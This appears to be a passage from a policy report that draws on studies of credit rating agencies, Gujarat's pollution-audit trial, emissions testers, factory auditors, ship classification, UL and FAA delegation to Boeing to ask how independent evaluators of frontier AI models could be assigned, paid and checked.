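The type of competitor seems to matter. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that S&P's entry into insurance, where A.M. Best had been the only rater, improved the quality of ratings. Vu and colleagues studied ratings of 132 governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's became more generous when Fitch expanded but stricter when the smaller DBRS did. They suspect that the large agencies saw no need to match DBRS's leniency and preferred to make DBRS look unreliable.

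In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after the Egan-Jones Ratings Company, a competitor that investors paid, began covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Xia's explanation was that S&P had more reason to fear embarrassment when a competitor with no stake in pleasing the issuer was rating the same company.

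Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those that investors were starting to watch closely for other reasons. If so, S&P might have taken more care with them anyway. The result is still encouraging for AI evaluators that developers do not pay, because it implies that such evaluators could improve the work of paid auditors without replacing them. But Egan-Jones could work from companies' public accounts, and no developer publishes anything as detailed about the dangers of its models.

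### The failures of 2008

The worst failures involved securitized debt, where a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool. In a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, investors in the top slice are paid first, and those in the lower slices absorb the first losses. The rating agency's opinion determines how large the top slice can be and still earn an AAA rating. A larger AAA slice is worth more to the bank but has smaller slices below it to absorb losses.

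Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and compared the size of the AAA slice that one leading agency approved with the size its own main model implied. The agency often adjusted the slice upward. The adjustments were largest for CDOs that did worst in the model, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA, the next rating down.

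An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model, for example if it trusts a pool's manager. Griffin and Tang could not find likely factors that explained the adjustments well, and the later downgrades suggest that the adjustments were mistakes. But their comparison cannot show why the agency made them, because wishful thinking about house prices would have led to much the same adjustments as a desire for fees.

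Other evidence points to commercial pressure on ratings. Vu and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang in which Moody's and S&P adjusted their ratings of securitized debt when they faced competition. They also describe a study in which Moody's inflated ratings most for these products as its revenue shifted toward them. Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, quotes a 2007 memorandum by Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel. McDaniel wrote that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality", because issuers hired whichever agency required the least protection beneath the top slice of debt. He also complained that investors did not want downgrades, which suggests that raters paid by investors could have conflicts of interest too.

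Ratings shopping was much easier for mortgage-backed securities than for corporate bonds. Corporate accounts are public, so an agency that lost the job could publish a rating anyway. The data on a mortgage pool belonged to the issuer, who could withhold it. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* adds that the agencies reportedly had too few staff and did too little checking, despite high profits.

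Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up. The commission called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Egan-Jones, another rating agency, was still quoting that verdict against its larger rivals in 2026.

### What the reforms changed

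A 2006 law had already created a registration process for rating agencies and let the SEC inspect them, but it forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. After the crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. GlobalCapital's *SIFMA Backs SEC Rating Agency Move* reported that the securities industry's trade body, initially wary of reform, supported an SEC proposal to remove nearly all of these references.

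Removing the references weakened the regulatory license but did not end it, because state insurance regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital insurers need. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) calls private ratings, which agencies show only to the issuer and a few investors, critical to those calculations. According to the SEC (2025), most of the private ratings that insurers use come from two agencies, KBRA and Egan-Jones, the investor-paid rival in Xia's study.

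Private contracts also preserve the large agencies' position. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, mutual funds, pension plans and insurers routinely require ratings from S&P or Moody's, and a major bond index excludes smaller agencies. Such rules can greatly affect an agency's influence. Until July 2005, the Lehman bond index classified a bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings, so a bond counted as junk if either agency rated it junk. Lehman then switched, without an order from any regulator, to the middle of the S&P, Moody's and Fitch ratings. Fitch's rating then decided the classification whenever the other two agencies disagreed about whether a bond was junk.

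Congress also tried to make the agencies more liable for their mistakes. For decades, an SEC rule had protected them from being sued as experts when issuers quoted their ratings in offering documents. Dodd–Frank repealed the rule in July 2010, and the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. But other SEC rules required the offering documents for many asset-backed securities to disclose ratings, so sales stalled and Ford's finance arm postponed a bond issue. Within days, SEC staff gave way and said they would not enforce the disclosure requirement.

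Prosecutors had more success. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion to settle federal and state claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay $864 million. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) cites these settlements as consistent with the view that neither reputation nor the fear of penalties had deterred the agencies. Both companies could afford the settlements. Moody's ratings business had $2.9 billion in revenue from outside customers in 2023, and at that rate its settlement equaled less than four months of revenue. S&P's settlement equaled about five months of its ratings revenue.

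The most ambitious proposal would have taken the choice of agency away from issuers. In May 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new securitized product. The final Act replaced the board with a study, which the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists as a December 2012 report to Congress. The SEC never adopted the system, so there is no direct evidence of whether assignment would have worked for ratings.

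The large agencies' market position has barely changed. S&P, Moody's and Fitch accounted for 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to the SEC. They took 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023. Excluding government bonds, which they dominate, their share of ratings is about 79%. KBRA and DBRS have won substantial shares of some kinds of securitized debt. Even so, S&P was able to raise its maximum standard fee for corporate issuers from 4.25 basis points of the amount borrowed in 2008 to 7.2 in 2021.

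### The five powers of a rating agency

The agencies' powers differ a good deal between the two main markets.

| Power | Corporate bonds | Securitized debt before 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Public accounts, plus private information from issuers that pay | Mostly what the issuer chose to supply |
| Publication without consent | Yes, through unpaid ratings | Rarely, because the issuer could withhold the data |
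| Setting the test | Yes | Yes, but issuers could choose the agency with the easiest one |
| Stopping deployment | No veto, but a low rating raises costs and excludes some buyers | Issuers needed a high rating to sell to many investors, but not from any particular agency |
| Tenure | Strong for S&P and Moody's, which rate nearly every public bond anyway | Weak, since issuers chose an agency for each deal |

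Ratings failed worst for securitized debt, where agencies needed consent to publish and issuers could easily replace them. That fits the economic models, but securitized debt was also newer and more complicated, and its ratings depended heavily on house prices.

By the standard set earlier for AI assurance providers, the agencies had influence comparable to that of the issuers. A bank that wanted an AAA rating had to put enough protection beneath the top slice to satisfy an agency, and banks did this in deal after deal. But competition kept reducing how much protection the agencies required, and each agency was reluctant to use the group's leverage on its own.

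A single agency can have leverage when no other agency will give the needed rating. Vu and colleagues note that for a time DBRS was the only agency that rated Portugal investment grade. Its rating kept Portuguese government bonds eligible as collateral at the European Central Bank and for its bond-buying program. A downgrade by DBRS, which few people outside finance had heard of, could have made the bonds ineligible for both.

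The agencies lost surprisingly little of this influence when their ratings proved inaccurate. Other investors could ignore a rating they distrusted, but a fund whose mandate named S&P could not easily do so, and issuers that wanted to sell to the fund had to meet its requirements. An AI certifier named in laws, insurance policies and purchasing contracts could likewise remain powerful long after experts stopped trusting it.

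### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Defaults are easy to count, so investors can use default records to check whether low-rated borrowers default more often than high-rated ones. KBRA reports that of 48,123 ratings it assigned between 2011 and 2025, 153 fell to D, its grade for default. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Financial Services Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) counts eight defaults in 2024 among the financial firms S&P rated, and its comparisons go back to 1981. Feedback is still slow, because an agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures.

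A checker of frontier AI would have a much smaller track record. If it passed 20 models a year and about 0.3% of them went badly wrong, the rate at which KBRA's ratings fell to D, there would be one failure roughly every 16 years. Within a normal career, nobody could tell a good checker from one whose passes failed twice as often. Evaluators can build a record sooner by predicting smaller things, such as how often a model will evade a safeguard, but accuracy on those may be weak evidence of accuracy on catastrophes.

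The 2008 crisis may be a better guide to severe AI accidents than ordinary bond defaults are. The agencies had decades of data on corporate bonds, and that record gave investors confidence in their ratings of mortgage securities. Those ratings then failed together because they relied on the same assumptions about the housing market. AI evaluators that use similar tests could also be wrong about many models at once, after years in which nothing had contradicted them.

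AI evaluators also have far fewer potential clients. S&P has more than 54,000 ratings of corporate issuers outstanding, so it can risk annoying almost any single company. It can also keep rating a company that refuses to deal with it, because securities law requires public companies to publish audited accounts. An AI evaluator shut out by a developer can still test a released model as an ordinary user, but it cannot access unreleased ones.

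## Field and natural experiments on inspectors paid by those they inspect

The Senate's plan to have a board assign rating agencies to securitized products never took effect, but the Indian state of Gujarat tried something similar with pollution auditors in 2009 and 2010. Researchers decided at random which plants took part, so the effect of the change is much easier to identify than it is with credit ratings, where the economy and the products were changing at the same time.

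Honest reports protect people only if the inspected party then changes its conduct or someone else makes it do so. The Gujarat trial is unusual in that it measured both the honesty of the reports and the conduct of the inspected parties.

### Gujarat's audit market before the trial

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

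The safeguards were good on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that nobody involved trusted the audits. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the required readings. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator was ignoring them, but lost.

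### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover proper work and a small profit.
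- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

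Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

### Whether the reports became truthful

The clearest evidence concerns particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The table shows the share of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

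| Plants | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit. The back-checks put 59% over it.

The auditors reported a cluster of readings just below the limit, but the back-checks did not show one. Such a cluster could arise without anyone lying if plants spent just enough on cleaning up to comply, or if a friendly regulator set the limit at a level most plants could already meet, but in either case the back-checks would have shown it too. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure a very low one properly.

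Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but the remaining cluster of particulate readings shows that some continued.

To check whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The terms of the job therefore mattered a great deal, whatever the auditors' character. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the good reputations of today's AI evaluators if their terms of work get worse.

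### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollutant concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believed the extreme readings were real because the same plants had long records of violations.

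The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Pollution could fall without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made the cuts, and they started far above the limits. The limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, was 30 milligrams per liter, but plants whose wastewater received no further treatment averaged 191. If a plant at that average achieved the typical improvement for water pollutants, 0.3 standard deviations, its reading would fall by 61 milligrams per liter to 130, still more than four times the limit.

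Only the dirtiest plants responded, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

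Of the five powers, the trial gave auditors tenure, at least for the year, because plants could not dismiss them. They could already report to the regulator without the plant's consent. They had no leverage of their own because they still could not close or fine a plant, but they made the regulator's existing power more useful by telling it where to look.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, although they called these numbers far from definitive.

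### Which part of the reform worked

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts would probably have failed alone:

- If auditors had received higher fees without back-checks, they could have pocketed the extra money and carried on inventing readings.
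- If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business, even with some back-checks.
- If the researchers had assigned auditors but left the fee at the market price, the auditors could not have afforded to do the work.

Assignment helps meet the earlier honesty condition by reducing what an auditor loses by refusing to cheat, and back-checks help by raising the chance of exposure. If an auditor falsified ten readings and each had a one-in-five chance of a back-check, there was an 89% chance that someone would re-measure at least one.

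The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under that system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But every auditor under the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers also reassigned auditors that January. Back-checks may also have had their own effect. Auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

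In January 2015, the regulator changed its rules in response to the trial. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research, auditors in Gujarat would now be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked. 3ie's summary does not mention central payment or accuracy pay. If the regulator left those out, the trial's results may not fully apply, since nobody has shown that two of the four parts work as well as all four. Duflo and colleagues also warned that the effect might fade over time, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

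### What more inspections achieved

The same researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat at about the same time, this one on the regulator's own inspectors. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, describes the design in its summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Of 960 highly polluting plants, 481 received extra inspections and 479 did not. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. This more than doubled the number of inspections. The regulator's power to punish plants stayed the same.

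Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. They attribute this to the extra inspections being assigned at random, which meant they found fewer extreme violators than inspections the regulator targeted. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from simulations based on the trial, so it is less certain than the finding that compliance barely changed.

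This fits what the audit trial found about penalties. Inspectors on random visits will often find a plant within the limits or slightly over them, and the regulator rarely did much about slight violations.

Assigning auditors at random helped in the audit trial because a plant could not pick a lenient one. In the inspection trial, the plants that got extra visits were chosen at random, which hurt because it made no use of what the regulator already knew about them. For AI, a public body could assign evaluators by lot and still direct most of their time to the models or dangers that worried it most.

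### Competition among vehicle testers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage cannot charge extra for a pass. But most garages also do repairs, and a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the garage the following year.

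They studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and asked whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars. After they accounted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood, each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that amounts to turning roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times this average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

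The garages were not part of an experiment, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But one comparison makes explanations other than leniency unlikely. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organization, such as a police department or a telephone company, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby.

The other comparison uses a difference in the test's rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks that the computer completes only after a good deal of driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these checks incomplete. Cars from 2001 onward could have only one, which made them harder to pass fraudulently. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost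 no effect on the newer ones. This difference is hard to explain without fraud.

For each additional rival, pass rates at new garages rose about four times as much as at established ones. New garages had few loyal customers, and 40% closed within a year, so they had less reason to protect a reputation for strictness. This resembles the finding that S&P and Moody's gave more generous ratings as Fitch grew, except that in New York the newcomers responded most strongly.

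Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from patterns in pass rates and did not measure exhaust emissions, so their evidence is about reports and does not show how many owners put off repairs because of lenient tests. It is still useful for interpreting the Gujarat trial, because New York already had a fixed price and some re-checking, and garages bent the rules anyway. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. A plausible reason for the continued leniency is that drivers could still choose their garage, which suggests that random assignment was an important part of Gujarat's package. But New York's re-checks may have been too rare or too easy to fool.

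### What predicts the violations factory auditors find

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditing companies to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Some of these audits have failed terribly. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan received a certificate for its working conditions a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

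*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It counted violations of rules such as those on child labor, working hours, wages and fire safety, and compared audits of the same factory at different times. Lasting differences between factories therefore cannot explain the results, although changes within a factory still could.

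Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base the decision on a factory's record. This makes it less likely that factories paid for their own audits only when conditions were already improving. But the payer was not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat experiment.

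Besides the influence of money, auditors recorded fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Short and colleagues thought that returning auditors might become too friendly with managers or keep looking at the problems they already knew about. Another possible explanation is that factories may have fixed what the same auditor had criticized last time. The researchers partly accounted for this by controlling for the number of previous audits at each factory.

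Unlike the Gujarat trial, this study had no back-checks. A longer list of violations may not be more accurate, since a nervous or inexperienced auditor might write up trivial matters. But the company's auditors used a common checklist, and it seems unlikely that factories became safer when they paid for their own audits.

In a companion paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that conditions improved more at factories that were at greater risk of public exposure and that supplied brands more sensitive to it. Improvement was also greater when the auditors were highly trained and when the program signaled a cooperative approach, especially when both were true. Fear of publicity may therefore have some of the effect that fear of the regulator had in Gujarat. An AI evaluator with the right to publish might have a similar effect, but only on a developer whose customers or investors cared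 about its findings.

### What would carry over to AI

Some of the arrangements in these studies would be fairly easy to copy. A public body could keep a list of qualified AI evaluators, assign one to each developer and pay the evaluators from a fund that all developers contribute to. Under Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, developers will commission their own audits from 2028, as Gujarat's plants did before the trial. Gujarat's old system shows that compulsory audits, certified auditors and the threat of being struck off are not enough if the client chooses the auditor and nobody checks the work.

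The small number of frontier developers makes assignment harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. If only three or four organizations could evaluate a frontier model properly, each developer would soon know all of them, and an evaluator that wanted consulting work later would know whom to please. An AI evaluator also takes longer to become useful than someone measuring chimney gases. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complicated fields should stay with a client for more than a year, because learning about a new one is expensive. But in the factory audits, returning auditors seemed to report less. One compromise would be to keep the same evaluator for several years and have a different team review its conclusions.

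Assignment also requires a way to make developers cooperate. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, yet roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in each year of the trial. Some had closed or did not think the rules applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspected that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. If AI developers could decline an evaluation without penalty, those with the most to hide would probably do so.

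Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy, because most of the dangers of AI have no agreed measure, as a pollutant does. In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker used the same equipment and procedures at the same chimney. If the auditor reported 140 and the back-checker found 400, the most likely explanation was that the auditor had made up the number. But two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because one asked better questions, gave the model better tools or spent longer on the task.

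A second evaluator could still repeat a fixed set of tests on the same version of the model. This would be practical for simple measures, such as how often the model refuses a standard list of dangerous requests, and it would catch invented results, but it would not reveal that the tests were too easy. Paying evaluators for accuracy would have the same weakness. If they earned more for agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to use the most conventional tests and not report unusual concerns. It would be safer to pay them for predictions that later events could confirm.

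## Case histories of certifiers in shipping, electrical goods, aircraft and medical devices

When a certifier refuses a certificate, the consequences depend mostly on whether another certifier will issue one and on the response of others, such as insurers, port officials, shopkeepers and customers. A refusal can keep a tanker in port, but a software company can sometimes switch to a cheaper auditor the same day.

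### Ships that lose class

A classification society is a private organization that writes technical rules for ships and surveys ships against them. The practice began in 1760 among insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London who wanted to know the condition of the ships they were insuring. Early societies gave ships grades. Today a ship is either "in" or "out" of class, depending on whether it meets its society's rules, according to *Classification societies* (2022) by IACS, the association of the largest societies. Shipowners pay for the surveys, which are annual, with a much more thorough one every five years.

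A ship that falls out of class soon has trouble earning money:

- **Insurance.** The Swedish Club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners, covers a ship only while it is in class with a society the club approves. West P&I, another mutual, warned owners in January 2026 that it may not cover losses from repairs that they failed to report to their society.
- **Flag.** Every merchant ship needs a country of registration, and MSIG Specialty Marine's *Flag & Class* (2026) notes that most commercial vessels also need a society that this country recognizes. Many governments hire the same societies to carry out their own compulsory safety inspections.
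- **Ports.** Inspectors can detain a foreign ship that lacks valid certificates.

Suppose a surveyor finds badly corroded steel in a cargo hold and gives the owner a month to replace it. The surveyor cannot arrest the ship, but the owner will almost certainly do the work, because otherwise the ship would be uninsured and few ports would accept it. Surveyors routinely impose conditions like this without a government order for each one. As a group, classification societies therefore have the kind of influence over shipowners described in this report's test for AI assurance providers.

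An individual classification society has much less leverage, because a shipowner can switch to another. The Swedish Club tells its members that the societies with "the strictest requirements and the tightest control" may not attract the most ships. The tanker *Erika*, built in 1975, moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998. In December 1999 it broke in two off Brittany while carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, and found that RINA had been imprudent in renewing the ship's certificate. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

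After the *Erika*, the European Union made it harder for owners to escape a strict society by switching. Under its present rules, the old society must give the new one the ship's complete history, and the new one cannot issue certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue surveys and repairs. The European Commission can also fine a society up to 5% of its turnover. Insurers have added checks too. The *Conditions of cover* of Gard, a large Norwegian insurer, allow it to inspect the records of any society that has ever classed the ship and require owners to tell it immediately if they switch societies.

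These rules leave owners free to choose a society but make the choice less useful to an owner with something to hide. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule fairly easily. Before taking on a developer, an evaluator would have to obtain the previous evaluator's findings, and the developer would have to consent to this in every contract.

Shipowners can still switch easily if another reputable society disagrees with the one that refused them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the main Western societies stopped serving Russian ships. The Indian Register of Shipping, also a member of IACS, then certified dozens of vessels managed by a Dubai unit of Russia's state shipping company. The Western societies had withdrawn because of sanctions, not safety, but the case shows that a refusal has little effect on shipowners who can get an equivalent certificate elsewhere.

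Courts have been inconsistent about making societies pay for mistakes. The tanker *Prestige*, which the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed, sank off Spain in 2002 and spilled more oil than the *Erika*. Spain sued ABS for roughly $1 billion, but an American appeals court ruled in 2012 that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness. The same court had already rejected a $264 million claim against ABS over a cruise ship wrecked in 1984. ABS had charged $85,000, and the court doubted that either side had meant it to take on so much risk for so small a fee. An AI evaluator could make the same argument, because its fee would be tiny compared with the harm from a dangerous model. It might not be liable unless a law or contract clearly made it so.

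The submersible *Titan* was unclassed when it imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. Its operator, OceanGate, had declined classification, arguing publicly that the process was too slow to keep up with innovation. In 2018, more than three dozen people in the industry signed a letter urging the company to reconsider. OceanGate could operate without a certificate because it never registered the vessel with any country, dived in international waters, and had customers who were willing to sign waivers. Frontier AI developers can also operate without certification today, though they have far more customers who might one day object.

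### How the UL mark became hard to avoid

No US federal law requires a toaster to carry the mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), but most large shops would hesitate to sell one without a mark from UL or a rival laboratory.

Fire insurers paid for UL's first laboratory, which opened in Chicago in 1894, when electric wiring was new and often caught fire. UL's founder, William Henry Merrill, had come to the city to inspect the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair. Insurers could charge more for a building with unapproved wiring or refuse to cover it, which gave builders a reason to ask for approved products and manufacturers a reason to submit theirs for testing. UL later came to rely on manufacturers' fees, adopting an issuer-pays model long before the rating agencies did.

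Local building codes added a second reason. Many American cities and states adopted the National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, under which a local inspector decides whether equipment is acceptable. Inspectors cannot practically test a circuit breaker on site, so they usually rely on a mark from a trusted laboratory. A builder who installs unmarked equipment may have to tear it out. Retailers added a third reason, because they did not want to be sued over fires in their customers' homes.

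The same thing happened much faster with hoverboards, self-balancing scooters that became popular in 2015. Some had batteries that caught fire, and no safety standard covered the whole device. UL wrote one within months. In February 2016 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, reported 52 fires in less than three months and told manufacturers and sellers that it could seize or recall boards that did not meet UL's standard. Large retailers had already begun removing boards from sale. UL had a usable test ready when the government and retailers wanted one, though it had no power to take hoverboards off the market itself.

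UL's competitors can earn fees by testing products against standards that UL wrote. The federal workplace safety agency has recognized other laboratories to do this testing since 1988. New York City's law on electric bicycles works the same way. Since September 2023, the city has let shops sell only e-bikes certified to a UL standard, but any accredited laboratory can certify them.

A shared test also limits the damage when manufacturers shop around. They can look for a faster or cheaper laboratory, but every laboratory is supposed to apply the same pass mark, whereas each rating agency had its own method and could loosen it. Laboratories can still be careless, so UL sends inspectors to factories without warning, typically several times a year, to check that the goods being produced match the sample that passed.

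UL also has little reason to give in to any one client. It had about 80,000 clients when its testing business sold shares to the public in 2024. If all of them were the same size, the honesty condition described earlier would require only a 1-in-80,000 chance of exposure. Their sizes differ greatly, so the required chance is higher for the largest clients.

UL probably succeeded partly because electrical fires were common, visible and expensive to insurers, who could see whether approved products burned less often. AI insurers have no such record of catastrophes to learn from.

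### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

An airliner needs two main approvals from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. An airline cannot fly passengers on a plane that lacks either, so the FAA's refusal has more force than a certifier's refusal in any of the other cases.

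The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and for decades it has appointed manufacturers' employees to do some of the work on its behalf. AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* describes how the agency went further in 2009 with a new arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, which let Boeing employees oversee tests and certify new designs and technologies for the FAA. A dedicated FAA office would review Boeing's internal reports and audit its inspections.

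These employees had excellent access to evidence, since they worked alongside the people who designed the planes. But Boeing paid them and made decisions about their careers. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A committee of the House of Representatives published these figures in 2020, in its inquiry into the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

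In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, a delay that Boeing judged could be catastrophic in real flight. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had not properly understood what MCAS did, partly because information about it was scattered across many documents.

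The committee put some of the blame on delegation, but it also criticized FAA managers for overruling their own engineers on safety questions after Boeing objected. Full-time government inspectors can be captured too, and taking the work away from Boeing's employees would not have solved that problem.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the larger 787 in 2022 (FAA, 2026). A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve each new member of Boeing's certification unit individually and made it illegal for the company to interfere with the members' work. But in September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for several alleged violations, including that a Boeing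 employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.

That same month, the FAA (2025) began returning certification to Boeing, announcing that the two would issue airworthiness certificates on alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and from July 20, 2026 it let Boeing certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft again.

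The alternating weeks resemble the back-checks in Gujarat and are better evidence than a promise to improve. However, the aircraft came off the same production lines while everyone knew the FAA was watching closely, so similar results in the two sets of weeks do not show what Boeing's unit will do once the FAA is watching less closely.

The FAA has been more cautious about designs. When it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other new or safety-critical features. So in 2026 the agency delegates the final check on each finished plane but pays much closer attention to anything new. A regulator of frontier AI would find it harder to divide the work this way, because almost everything important about a new model is new.

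### PIP and Europe's notified bodies

A manufacturer cannot sell breast implants in the European Union without the CE mark, which requires a certificate from a "notified body". These bodies are mostly private organizations that national governments have designated. The manufacturer chooses one, pays it, and can sell throughout the EU if the product passes. A refusal has legal force, but dozens of other bodies may be willing to assess the product again. In 2012, undercover journalists posing as manufacturers found bodies prepared to approve a fictitious hip implant modeled on one that its maker had recalled.

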